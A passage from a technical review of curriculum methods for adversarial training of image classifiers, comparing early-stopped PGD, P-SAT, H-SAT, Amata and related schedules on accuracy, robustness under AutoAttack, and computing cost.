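The table shows a made-up attack on one image at two points in training, with K set to 10. The probability gap is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, so the network is wrong when the gap is positive.

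| Steps taken | Gap early in training | Gap late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

With τ = 0, the attack stops after three steps early in training and after seven later on. With τ = 2, it stops after five and nine steps, respectively. Fixed-strength training would take all ten steps at both stages, and early in training it would end with an image that the network gets almost completely wrong.

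With τ = 0, the attack leaves an image unaltered if the network already mislabels it. A network with random weights mislabels about nine tenths of CIFAR-10, so training starts much like CAT's lesson 0. Later, the unaltered images are the hardest ones, which the network still mislabels. As with batch mixing, some of the method's clean accuracy could come from these unaltered images rather than from the gradual increase in attack strength.

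### Adversarial examples deep inside other classes

The main argument for stopping early is that PGD can move an image far into another class. In the paper's two-class illustration, the altered points have clearly crossed the decision boundary by the sixth step, and by the tenth they lie among the unaltered points of the other class. The network then has to give different labels to neighboring points. The researchers call this overlap cross-over mixture and argue that it distorts the boundary and lowers clean accuracy.

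To look for the same effect inside real networks, they trained an eight-layer network on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and deer, then added adversarial examples and plotted the seventh layer's output in two dimensions. The two classes formed separate groups for unaltered images but overlapped heavily after PGD(20). With early-stopped PGD, the classes stayed mostly separate. A wide network trained on all ten classes gave similar plots for deer, horses and trucks.

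These plots show that strong attacks disturb a network's internal features, but any successful attack must do that. A picture of a bird altered by at most 8/255 still looks like a bird, so the overlap is in the network's representation, not in the pictures. Adversarial training is meant to remove this weakness. The plots are therefore better evidence that strong examples are hard to learn from at first than that a network should never train on them.

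### Why the number of steps grows

The researchers measured the strength of the attack by tracking the average number of PGD steps per image over 100 epochs, with τ from 0 to 3. The average rose gradually on an eight-layer network, a ResNet-18 and a wide network. It also rose slightly at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value. They concluded that the networks were becoming more robust, particularly at those two points.

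Stopping the attack early creates a curriculum without a preset schedule, since each image gets more PGD iterations only when fewer no longer fool the network. However, a rising iteration count only shows that PGD takes longer to succeed. The count would also rise if the network learned to mask its gradients, making them less useful for finding adversarial examples.

Geometry-aware training, a later method, shows the danger of relying on this number. It gives more weight to images that need fewer PGD steps to fool the network. With a maximum of ten steps, the weight is close to 1 for an image that is wrong from the start, 0.5 for one that takes five steps, and close to 0 for one that survives all ten. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, tested the method on a wide CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 67.27% under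 PGD(20) but only 46.41% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.50% and 53.98% for fixed-strength training. They attributed the large drop under AutoAttack to gradient masking.

### The effect of the tolerance

The friendly training experiments varied τ, the number of extra steps, from 0 to 10 on an eight-layer network and a ResNet-18, with five training runs for each value. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ increased. Robust accuracy under FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack and PGD with up to 100 steps rose until about τ = 2, then levelled off. The paper therefore recommends values from 0 to 3.

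The paper criticizes the hand-tuned sequences of CAT and dynamic training, but its own main CIFAR-10 result also uses a schedule, in which τ starts at 0 and rises to 1 at epoch 50 and 2 at epoch 90. The network's predictions determine the number of steps for each image, but a person still decides when to raise τ.

### Results on a wide network

For the main test, the researchers trained the wide network five times for 120 epochs, using at most ten steps of about 1.8/255. They trained it with a budget of 8/255 and again with 16/255, and tested both versions at 8/255. All figures in the table are percentages.

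| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD(20) | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 87.30 | 56.10 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34 | 65.52 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00 | 65.94 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

At the usual training budget, friendly training had two points more clean accuracy than fixed-strength training and about the same accuracy under PGD(20) and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Dynamic training was 2.6 points more accurate than friendly training under PGD(20) but 4.3 points less accurate on clean images. Doubling the training budget raised friendly training's accuracy under PGD(20) by about four points but erased its gain in clean accuracy. Raising the number of PGD steps at test time to 100 lowered its accuracy by less than a point at either training budget, whereas the accuracy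 of CAT's unquantized networks collapsed under longer attacks.

Both baseline results are copied from Wang and colleagues' table, so differences in training settings could easily explain the two-point gain in clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues later retested early-stopped PGD.

Early stopping makes training with a large perturbation budget less demanding. Four steps of 1.8/255 change an input value by at most about 7/255, which is within both budgets, so an attack that ends within four steps is the same under either one. The larger budget matters only for images whose attacks run longer.

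Experiments on ResNet-18 support this explanation. As the training budget increased on CIFAR-10, the robustness of fixed-strength training rose slightly, then fell sharply above about 15/255. Friendly training stayed robust at larger budgets, although with τ = 3 it also declined above about 23/255. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell for both methods above about 19/255, even where accuracy under PGD was still rising. The researchers explained that the two attacks use different losses, so they produce different examples. Early stopping did not prevent this mild form of attack overfitting.

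Early stopping also works with other training losses. TRADES, a common alternative to fixed-strength training, combines the usual loss on unaltered images with a penalty when an attack changes the network's predictions. Adding early stopping to TRADES raised clean accuracy on a wide network from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy under PGD(20) fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect on ResNet-18, where clean accuracy rose from 82.41% to 82.96% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.63% to 49.83%. The AutoAttack difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

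### A cap on difficulty

Sitawarin and colleagues developed a similar method independently, and described it in a way that covers most of the other curricula too. They kept the usual inner maximization but added a limit on how difficult the altered image may be:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y), subject to ψ(x + δ) ≤ λ

The function ψ measures difficulty, and the cap λ rises during training until it no longer restricts the attack. The result is a curriculum over budgets if ψ is the size of the perturbation, and dynamic training if ψ is minus FOSC. CAT fits this form less well because the number of PGD steps is not a function of the altered image.

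Their first method, P-SAT, uses the probability gap from the example above as ψ. The gap runs from −1, when the network is certain of the correct label, to 1, when it is certain of a wrong one. PGD continues on an image while the gap is no higher than λ. In the early column of the example, λ = 0 stops the attack after three steps, λ = 1/3 after four and λ = 2/3 after six, while λ = 1 allows all ten. The last step can take the gap above λ. For example, when λ = 2/3, the gap rises from 0.65 to 0.80.

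With λ = 0, P-SAT has the same stopping rule as friendly training with no tolerance. As training continues, P-SAT allows mistakes with higher confidence, whereas friendly training allows more steps. One extra step may barely change the network's output for one image and completely change it for another, so a cap on the gap controls difficulty more directly than a cap on steps.

With only two classes, stopping at the cap solves the restricted problem exactly. If the correct class has probability p, the wrong class has probability 1 − p, so a gap of at most λ means that p is at least (1 − λ)/2. This is the same as limiting the loss to −log((1 − λ)/2), which is 0.69 for λ = 0 and 1.39 for λ = 0.5. The attack can stop when it reaches this limit, since a higher loss would put the gap above λ. With more classes, the limit also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong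 classes, so stopping early is only an approximation.

The second method, H-SAT, measures difficulty by the curvature of the loss as the network's weights change. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Computing this eigenvalue for every image at every PGD step would be far too slow, so Sitawarin and colleagues estimated it by moving the weights slightly along the gradient and measuring how far the loss departed from a straight line. They also used one gradient for each group of 32 images. The rank correlation between the estimates and the exact values for individual images was only 0.61 to 0.65.

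Because the estimates vary so much between networks, H-SAT has no fixed threshold. At each PGD step, the attack changes a fraction λ of the batch, starting with the images of lowest curvature. Even with these shortcuts, training took about 50% longer.

Curvature is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. For a two-class logistic loss, the second derivative with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but 0.09 when p is either 0.9 or 0.1. H-SAT can therefore keep strengthening the attack on an image that the network gets badly wrong.

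### Larger budgets and rougher loss surfaces

Sitawarin and colleagues chose these measures because they expected an easy start to lead training to smoother parts of the loss surface, the loss viewed as a function of the weights. Their argument builds on Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, who proved a limit on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss R can differ between two sets of weights:

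‖∇R(θ₁) − ∇R(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

A and B measure how quickly the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the image. Only the first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, so the gradient of the adversarial loss can jump, and the possible jump grows with ε. A jump occurs where a tiny change in the weights makes a completely different perturbation the worst one.

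Liu and colleagues illustrated this with a model that has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attacker raises the loss by increasing x to 1 + ε if θ is positive, or by decreasing x to 1 − ε if θ is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore changes from (1 − ε)/2 just below θ = 0 to (1 + ε)/2 just above it.

With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, but training can still reduce the loss by making θ negative. With ε = 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions and the best weight is zero, which makes the model ignore its input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens to every linear classifier when ε is large enough. The proof does not extend to deep networks, though small ones can fail in the same way.

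They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 8/255. With larger budgets, gradients were smaller during the first 2,000 batches and the network left its starting region more slowly. At the end of training, gradients were larger with larger budgets and had not vanished. The largest Hessian eigenvalues increased with the budget, so the final weights lay in sharper minima.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues raised ε gradually from zero. With a linear increase, ResNet-18's clean accuracy barely changed, from 81.38% to 81.45%, but its lowest accuracy across five attacks rose from 42.74% to 44.31%. A VGG network, an older design, gained mostly clean accuracy, which rose 4.7 points, compared with 0.3 points under its worst attack. Both results favour starting with small perturbations.

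This theory does not directly support CAT, which uses the full budget from lesson 1 onwards. The theory fits early stopping better, because an attack that stops after a few small steps has not used its whole budget. Sitawarin and colleagues confirmed that the average size of the perturbations increased during training with both P-SAT and H-SAT.

### Smoothness and the train-test gap

Sitawarin and colleagues tracked three measures of roughness on CIFAR-10: the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the size of the gradient. All three fluctuated until epoch 40, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value. After that, both curricula were consistently smoother than fixed-strength training. P-SAT had the lowest eigenvalues, and H-SAT had the smallest gradients.

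A smoother loss surface is supposed to help a network generalize. Over the last 20 epochs, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 2.42 ± 0.18 points for fixed-strength training, 2.08 ± 0.21 for H-SAT and 2.33 ± 0.24 for P-SAT (95% confidence intervals). H-SAT's gap is probably smaller than fixed-strength training's, though only by a third of a point. P-SAT's gap is 0.09 points smaller, which is well within the error.

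The paper describes the order of these gaps as consistent with the Hessian measurements, but P-SAT had the smoothest surface by those measurements, while H-SAT had the smallest gap. Only the gradient sizes follow the same order as the gaps. Liu and colleagues also cautioned that the link between flat minima and generalization is disputed, since rescaling the weights of some networks can make a minimum look sharper without changing the network's outputs. The experiments therefore provide much stronger support for the claim that these curricula smooth the loss surface than for the claim that smoothing reduces overfitting.

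### Accuracy under AutoAttack

Sitawarin and colleagues trained all the methods themselves, kept the weights with the best robust accuracy on validation images, and tested them with AutoAttack. This makes their comparison more reliable than comparisons that take baseline results from other papers. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent. The small network is a 20-layer ResNet.

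| Training method | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-100, wide | CIFAR-100, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 86.18 / 49.72 | 80.67 / 45.19 | 60.77 / 24.54 | 51.76 / 21.93 |
| TRADES | 88.08 / 45.83 | 80.50 / 45.77 | 58.27 / 23.57 | 54.73 / 20.17 |
| Dynamic | 86.72 / 45.38 | 81.83 / 42.97 | 54.71 / 20.35 | 54.65 / 20.85 |
| H-SAT | 85.56 / 47.25 | 81.85 / 44.88 | 61.33 / 25.43 | 56.64 / 22.25 |
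| P-SAT | 86.84 / 50.75 | 83.99 / 44.54 | 62.95 / 24.56 | 57.90 / 22.93 |

P-SAT had higher clean accuracy than fixed-strength training in all four cases, by 0.7 to 6.1 points. Its robust accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 1.0 point higher. This is good evidence that a curriculum can improve clean accuracy while roughly preserving robustness, and that the gain is larger in small networks, as it was for Wang and colleagues.

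Dynamic training did much worse than in its original evaluation. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, its clean accuracy was half a point higher than that of fixed-strength training, but its robustness was more than four points lower.

P-SAT's smaller gains are less certain because the table doesn't include variation between training runs. The researchers used different schedules for λ across datasets and networks. For dynamic training at 8/255, they started the threshold at its published initial value and lowered it to zero over 80 epochs.

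### Budgets at which fixed-strength training fails

The largest differences appeared at larger budgets. On MNIST, a budget of ε = 0.45 lets the attacker change a pixel by 45% of the range from black to white. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten ImageNet classes. The cells again give clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | MNIST, 0.45 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 | Imagenette, 24/255 |
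|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 11.22 / 11.22 | 63.66 / 23.78 | 41.68 / 15.21 | 49.10 / 28.00 | 42.55 / 21.05 |
| Dynamic | 97.98 / 65.71 | 57.28 / 18.94 | 31.21 / 14.36 | 66.20 / 30.30 | 52.50 / 24.50 |
| H-SAT | 98.35 / 54.10 | 64.27 / 23.19 | 49.85 / 13.35 | 69.10 / 35.45 | 47.50 / 27.75 |
| P-SAT | 97.87 / 58.50 | 66.99 / 22.42 | 52.58 / 12.24 | 72.20 / 31.25 | 62.15 / 20.00 |

On MNIST, the fixed-strength network gave the same output for every image, while all three curricula produced working classifiers. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimizers, learning rates and random seeds, but could not get fixed-strength training to work at any budget of 0.35 or more. TRADES reached 97.36% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. At the easier budget of 0.3, fixed-strength training worked and reached 85.47% robust accuracy, compared with 92.00% for P-SAT and 80.71% for H-SAT.

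Training can still succeed at budgets above 0.35. Liu and colleagues trained a different small network on MNIST at a constant ε of 0.4, and it kept at least 80% accuracy under each of their five attacks. Increasing ε gradually raised this figure to about 83% and made training work over a wider range of learning rates. Starting with weaker attacks thus seems to make training more reliable at large budgets, even where careful tuning might also work.

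Sitawarin and colleagues said that the benefit of their methods grows with the budget, but it did not grow steadily in their results. They judged methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy. On the small CIFAR-10 network, P-SAT beat fixed-strength training on this sum by 2.7 points at 8/255, 2.0 at 16/255 and 7.9 at 24/255. On Imagenette, its advantage fell from 26.4 points at 16/255 to 18.6 at 24/255. The sum can also rise while robustness falls. The 7.9-point advantage on CIFAR-10 combined a gain of 10.9 points in clean accuracy with a loss of 3.0 points in robust accuracy, a fifth of what fixed-strength training had achieved.

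### A separate budget for each image

Another way to match the attack to each image is to change the attack's budget, ε. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives each training image its own ε, which increases when PGD fails to fool the network and decreases when it succeeds. Training begins with about ten epochs at a uniform ε, because an untrained network's random predictions would otherwise shrink every image's budget. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34%, and accuracy under PGD(1000) rose from 44.84% to 46.54%.

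On ImageNet, the effect depended on the size of the test attack. Compared with ResNet-50 trained at a fixed 16/255, the adaptive version raised clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and was also more robust at 4/255 and 8/255. At 16/255, however, its robust accuracy was only 22.72%, compared with 35.82% for the fixed version. Training on images with small perturbation budgets does not make the network resistant to the largest perturbations.

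Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) started every image's budget at zero and raised it each time the attack failed. The title of their paper, *CAT*, stands for customized adversarial training and does not refer to the 2018 method. They also made the target labels less certain as the budget grew, because they reasoned that a network should not be fully confident about an image near a class boundary. They reported 93.48% clean accuracy and 73% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

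When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the released code on a similar wide network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.78%, compared with 49.72% for fixed-strength training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it was zero. They suspected that the softened labels had caused gradient masking. They also noted that both methods try to keep training examples at the decision boundary, whereas P-SAT later pushes them past it. They expected staying at the boundary to favour clean accuracy over robustness.

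## Fixed step schedules and their computing cost

Generating adversarial examples takes most of the computation in adversarial training, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still listed this computation as a major limitation in 2026. A curriculum that starts with few PGD steps could therefore be worth using even if it made networks no more robust. Cai and colleagues claimed that their basic curriculum significantly shortens training, but they gave no timings.

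### Counting gradient passes

Each PGD step takes one gradient pass, forwards and then backwards through the network, and each weight update takes another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, therefore count k + 1 passes per batch for training on PGD(k). Fixed-strength training with PGD(7) takes eight passes per batch.

If CAT's eight CIFAR-10 lessons all last equally long, the computation per update rises from one pass to eight and averages 4.5 passes. Batch mixing reduces this further because an image in lesson l gets l/2 PGD steps on average.

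| Training method | Average attack steps | Passes per image | Share of fixed-strength cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PGD(7) | 7 | 8 | 100% |
| Basic curriculum | 3.5 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 1.75 | 2.75 | 34% |

### Costs that reduce CAT's savings

The lessons probably differ in length, because CAT moves on only when accuracy stops improving. If lesson 7 took half of the training time and the other seven lessons split the rest evenly, the average would rise to 6 passes for the basic curriculum and 3.5 with batch mixing.

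CAT also attacks the validation images after every epoch, at every strength up to the current lesson's. These attacks cannot share steps because each uses a different step size. In lesson 7 they take 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 passes per validation image, and the average over eight lessons of equal length is 10.5. With one validation image for every ten training images, this adds about one pass per training image.

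In the settings that Pang and colleagues collected, CAT also trains for longer than fixed-strength training, with 300 epochs against 200. Over 200 epochs, fixed-strength training takes 1,600 passes per image. With equal lessons and the validation attacks above, CAT with batch mixing takes about 1,140, or 29% fewer. The basic curriculum takes about 1,665, slightly more than fixed-strength training.

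Training time is not exactly proportional to the number of passes either. *TAET* reports 54 seconds per epoch with five training steps, 85 with ten, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, or about 23 seconds plus 6.2 seconds per step. The fixed 23 seconds is nearly as long as four attack steps take, but it counts as only one pass. At these speeds, an average epoch of the mixed curriculum would take about half as long as an epoch of PGD(7), not a third.

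### Amata's linear schedule

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, designed a step schedule specifically to save time. They reasoned that a network learning its first features does not need precise adversarial examples. At epoch t out of T, Amata sets the number of steps K and the step size α as follows:

Kₜ = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T

αₜ = τ/Kₜ

On CIFAR-10, the number of PGD iterations K rose from 2 to 10 over 100 epochs. With τ set to 20/255, the step size τ/K fell from 10/255 to 2/255. The step sizes in each attack therefore always add up to 20/255, which is 2.5 times the perturbation budget of 8/255, whereas in CAT they add up to exactly the budget.

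Amata's cost is easy to predict because it has no validation attacks and Ye and colleagues trained it for as many epochs as the baseline. An average of six steps means seven passes, or 64% of the 11 passes that PGD(10) needs, and the measured time was 62% of the baseline's. With equal numbers of epochs, no linear schedule can save more than half of the passes, even if it starts at zero steps.

### Choosing the schedule as a control problem

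Ye and colleagues justified the rising schedule with optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. They wanted to minimize:

Φ(θ_T) + γ · ∫ K_s ds

Φ is the final network's loss on adversarial examples, K_s is the number of attack steps at time s in training, and γ is the penalty for each attack step. A higher γ favours saving time over robustness.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, gives a condition that every optimal schedule must meet. At each moment, the attack settings must maximize the benefit of the next weight update minus the price of the steps. The true benefit is the effect on the final loss, which is expensive to calculate for a deep network. Ye and colleagues used a short-sighted substitute, G, the squared size of the gradient that updates the weights. It estimates how much one small update will lower the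 current loss. Their test of a schedule is:

C = max over α, K of [ G(α, K) − γK ] − [ G(αₜ, Kₜ) − γKₜ ]

C is the gap between the best available score and the schedule's score, so it is zero when no other settings would do better at that moment. With γ = 0.04, the value used on MNIST, ten extra steps are worthwhile only if they raise G by more than 0.4.

| MNIST training | C | Robust accuracy | Time (seconds) |
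|---|---|---|---|
| PGD(10) | 7.82 | 68.07% | 308 |
| PGD(20) | 1.52 | 85.23% | 567 |
| PGD(40) | 1.20 | 90.56% | 1,086 |
| Amata, 10 to 40 steps | 0.68 | 91.46% | 760 |
| Amata, 5 to 40 steps | 0.54 | 91.47% | 698 |

Amata had the lowest C and the highest robust accuracy, which the paper usually measures on MNIST with PGD(40). But the two shorter baselines may have been at a disadvantage. The paper gives a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 for PGD training on MNIST. With those settings, ten steps from the unaltered image can use only a third of the budget, and 20 steps only two thirds. Amata takes larger steps when it takes fewer of them, so part of its advantage could come from the step size.

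Ye and colleagues also solved a small example exactly, with one weight θ, one input x and the loss θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/(θ² + 1). The attack starts at x = 0, and the loss peaks at x = θ. Training moves θ towards zero, which makes the peak sharper. If the step size times the number of steps must equal τ, the best number of steps at time t is 2τ/(θ₀²e^(−2t) + 1), where θ₀ is the initial weight. With τ = 20 and θ₀ = 3, the best number rises from 4 at t = 0 towards 40.

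The best step size in this example, (θ² + 1)/2, takes the attack to the peak in a single step. The gradient there is zero, so the remaining steps do nothing. The number of steps rises only because the rule links it to the shrinking step size. The example therefore supports using smaller steps later in training, but not using more steps.

Plots of the loss on MNIST are better evidence for adding steps. In the first epoch, PGD(2) reached about the same loss as PGD(40), but by the eighth epoch it fell well short.

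### Amata's accuracy and training times

For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Ye and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with each method on the same hardware for 100 epochs.

| Training method | Clean | PGD(20) | Carlini–Wagner | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.75% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 35 |
| PGD(2) | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 115 |
| PGD(10) | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 385 |
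| Friendly | 89.30% | 41.34% | 41.16% | 243 |
| Dynamic | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 435 |
| Amata | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 238 |

Amata matched the accuracy of PGD(10) training on clean images and under the PGD(20) attack, and did slightly better under the Carlini–Wagner attack. This supports using the schedule to save time, but clean accuracy barely improved. Dynamic training took 13% longer than PGD(10) training, so starting with weak attacks does not always save time.

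According to the paper's abstract, Amata achieves similar or better robustness in about a third to a half of the usual time, but only some of the results fit this claim. On CIFAR-10, Amata brought robust error below 55% in 51 minutes, 44% of the 116 minutes PGD(10) needed, but its full training run took 62% of PGD(10)'s time. On MNIST, Amata reached 96% robust accuracy in about 28% of PGD(40)'s time when tested with a PGD(20) attack, and in 60% when tested with PGD(60).

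The savings were smaller on larger images. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, Amata raised the number of steps from 10 to 20 and took 31% less time than PGD(20) to reach 28% robust accuracy. After full training, it had 66.1% clean accuracy and 28.3% accuracy under PGD(100), compared with 65.7% and 28.5% for the baseline.

On ImageNet, Ye and colleagues combined Amata with "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient pass to update both the image and the weights. Raising the number of repeats from two to four during training, instead of always using four, cut the time needed to reach 30% robust accuracy from 1,318 minutes to 948. Final clean accuracy was 59.7% instead of 60.57%, and accuracy under PGD(50) was 31.0% instead of 31.3%.

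Wang, Zhang and colleagues also gradually increased the number of repeats in free training, starting from one. Adding a repeat every three epochs takes 22 passes per image over ten epochs, compared with 40 for free training with four repeats and 80 for PGD(7). They reported robustness comparable to that of free training with four repeats. Another version adds a repeat when the gradients with respect to the images grow too large, so nobody has to choose in advance the epochs at which repeats are added.

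### Delayed adversarial training

In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma reduced the curriculum to two stages, training first on unaltered images and then on PGD(10) examples. They had tested a fully trained network on adversarial examples made against its earlier versions, and it classified those from the first epochs almost as well as unaltered images. They concluded that these early examples contribute little to training. The test does not prove this, because an example that no longer fools the final network may still have helped to train it.

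Training switches to PGD(10) when the loss on unaltered images levels off, meaning it comes within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs. Switching after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 lowered both clean and robust accuracy on a wide CIFAR-10 network, so a network that has finished ordinary training is a poor starting point.

The table compares fixed PGD(10) training with the delayed version. Each cell gives the fixed result followed by the delayed one.

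| Dataset and network | Time (hours) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | 14.7 → 7.8 | 86.8% → 87.9% | 48.5% → 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6.8 → 3.7 | 75.2% → 74.4% | 41.0% → 41.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.5 → 1.6 | 73.8% → 72.8% | 37.0% → 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 44.2% → 46.6% | 15.2% → 15.2% |

Delayed training saved 36–47% of the time in these four cases without lowering robust accuracy, but its effect on clean accuracy was inconsistent. These results suggest that a curriculum can save time without CAT's intermediate lessons, although Gupta and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly.

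The time saved also depends on how long the baseline trains. When the team roughly halved the number of epochs for the wide network, delayed training took 6.8 hours instead of 9.5, a saving of only 28%. Stopping both methods early gave the largest savings, up to 64%, but the stopping rule used the loss on test images, so the accuracies reported for those runs may be slightly too high.

### Cheaper attacks within each batch

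Two papers from 2025 reduce the computation needed without reducing the number of PGD steps. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, made use of how little successive steps change an image. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, each step after the first few changed the input to every layer by about 1% or less.

The Spiking-PGD attack compares each layer's input with its input at the previous step. If the relative change is below a threshold ρ, the layer reuses its old output. Reuse would normally cut off the gradient, so the method passes a substitute gradient back through the layer. During training, ρ falls from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs, at a rate set by λ. The early attacks therefore take less computation but are less precise than the later, exact ones.

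| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | Robust | Share of full computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 80.18% | 48.75% | 100% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 1 | 85.25% | 43.66% | 28% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 2 | 82.33% | 47.45% | 44% |
| Falling threshold, λ = 3 | 81.09% | 48.88% | 56% |
| Constant threshold, ρ = 0.025 | 80.52% | 48.78% | 45% |

Hou and colleagues claimed comparable performance for under 30% of the computation with λ = 2, but their table lists 44% for that setting, and the run that used 28% lost five points of robust accuracy. They did not specify which attack they used to measure robust accuracy. The percentages also count operations rather than time, and the backward pass still goes through the reused layers, so the actual speed-up is probably smaller.

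A constant threshold of ρ = 0.025 matched ordinary PGD with 45% of the computation, so most of the saving does not require a curriculum. But constant thresholds were hard to tune. Raising ρ to 0.035 lowered robust accuracy to 41.15% and increased computation to 52% of ordinary PGD's.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, ran PGD(10) on only a quarter of each batch, favouring images near a class boundary. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD(40) from 38.02% to 40.25% and cut training time by 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, though the paper describes the reduction as nearly twofold. Their PGD(40) test seems weak, because a network trained only on unaltered images scored 11.55% on it, while a similarly trained network in the *Amata* comparison scored zero under PGD(20).

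### Learned attack settings and AutoAttack

The papers on Amata, delayed training, Spiking-PGD and data selection report no AutoAttack results, so the time they save could come with an undetected loss of robustness. Such a loss can be large. In *TAET*, using five steps instead of ten throughout training saved 36% of the time per epoch but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.17% to 19.77%. Other researchers have reported AutoAttack results for early-stopped PGD, which took 37% less time than PGD(10) in the *Amata* comparison.

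Jia, Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack in *LAS-AT*, but their method makes training slower. A second network, the strategy network, chooses the budget, step size and number of steps for each image. It learns to choose attacks that raise the classifier's current loss and also make the classifier more accurate on adversarial and unaltered images after its next update. The number of steps is discrete and has no gradient, so the strategy network learns through reinforcement learning.

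On ResNet-18, training with settings learned by a strategy network took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for fixed-strength training. Updating the strategy network as often as possible raised this to 1,378 minutes. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, learned settings raised clean accuracy from 85.17% to 86.23% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.69% to 53.58%.

The strategy network produced a curriculum without a preset schedule. Its perturbation budgets were spread between 3/255 and 15/255 at first and were mostly large later. Since the test budget was 8/255, some of the gain could come from training on larger perturbations rather than from the order of the budgets.

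## Whether the gains hold under stronger attacks and matched training

In their survey, Bai and colleagues concluded that curriculum methods make networks more accurate on unaltered images while preserving robustness. They suggested that weak attacks early in training help a network generalize. However, the survey's table of published results can't be used to test this, because it omits clean accuracies and mixes networks and attacks. It lists friendly training at 49.86% and dynamic training at 42.40%, both under PGD(20) but on different networks. It lists CAT at 69.27% under PGD(7), but Cai and colleagues reported that figure for a quantized network under their whole collection of attacks.

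A fair test would train the same network with and without the curriculum, keeping all other settings the same, and then evaluate both versions against an attack that differs from the one used in training.

### Early-stopped PGD with matched settings

Pang and colleagues ran this kind of test on CIFAR-10, using the early-stopped PGD from friendly training. They trained every network for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the weights with the best accuracy under PGD(10). In the early-stopped runs, they raised the tolerance τ (the number of extra steps after the network's first mistake) by one at two preset epochs. Other runs always used PGD(10) but raised ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs.

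All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training method | ResNet-18: clean | PGD(10) | AutoAttack | Wide: clean | PGD(10) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 | 88.29 | 56.06 | 50.19 |
| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 | 88.25 | 55.49 | 49.44 |
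| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 | 88.81 | 56.41 | 49.81 |
| ε raised over 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 | 86.66 | 56.25 | 51.88 |
| ε raised over 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 | 86.43 | 56.37 | 52.06 |
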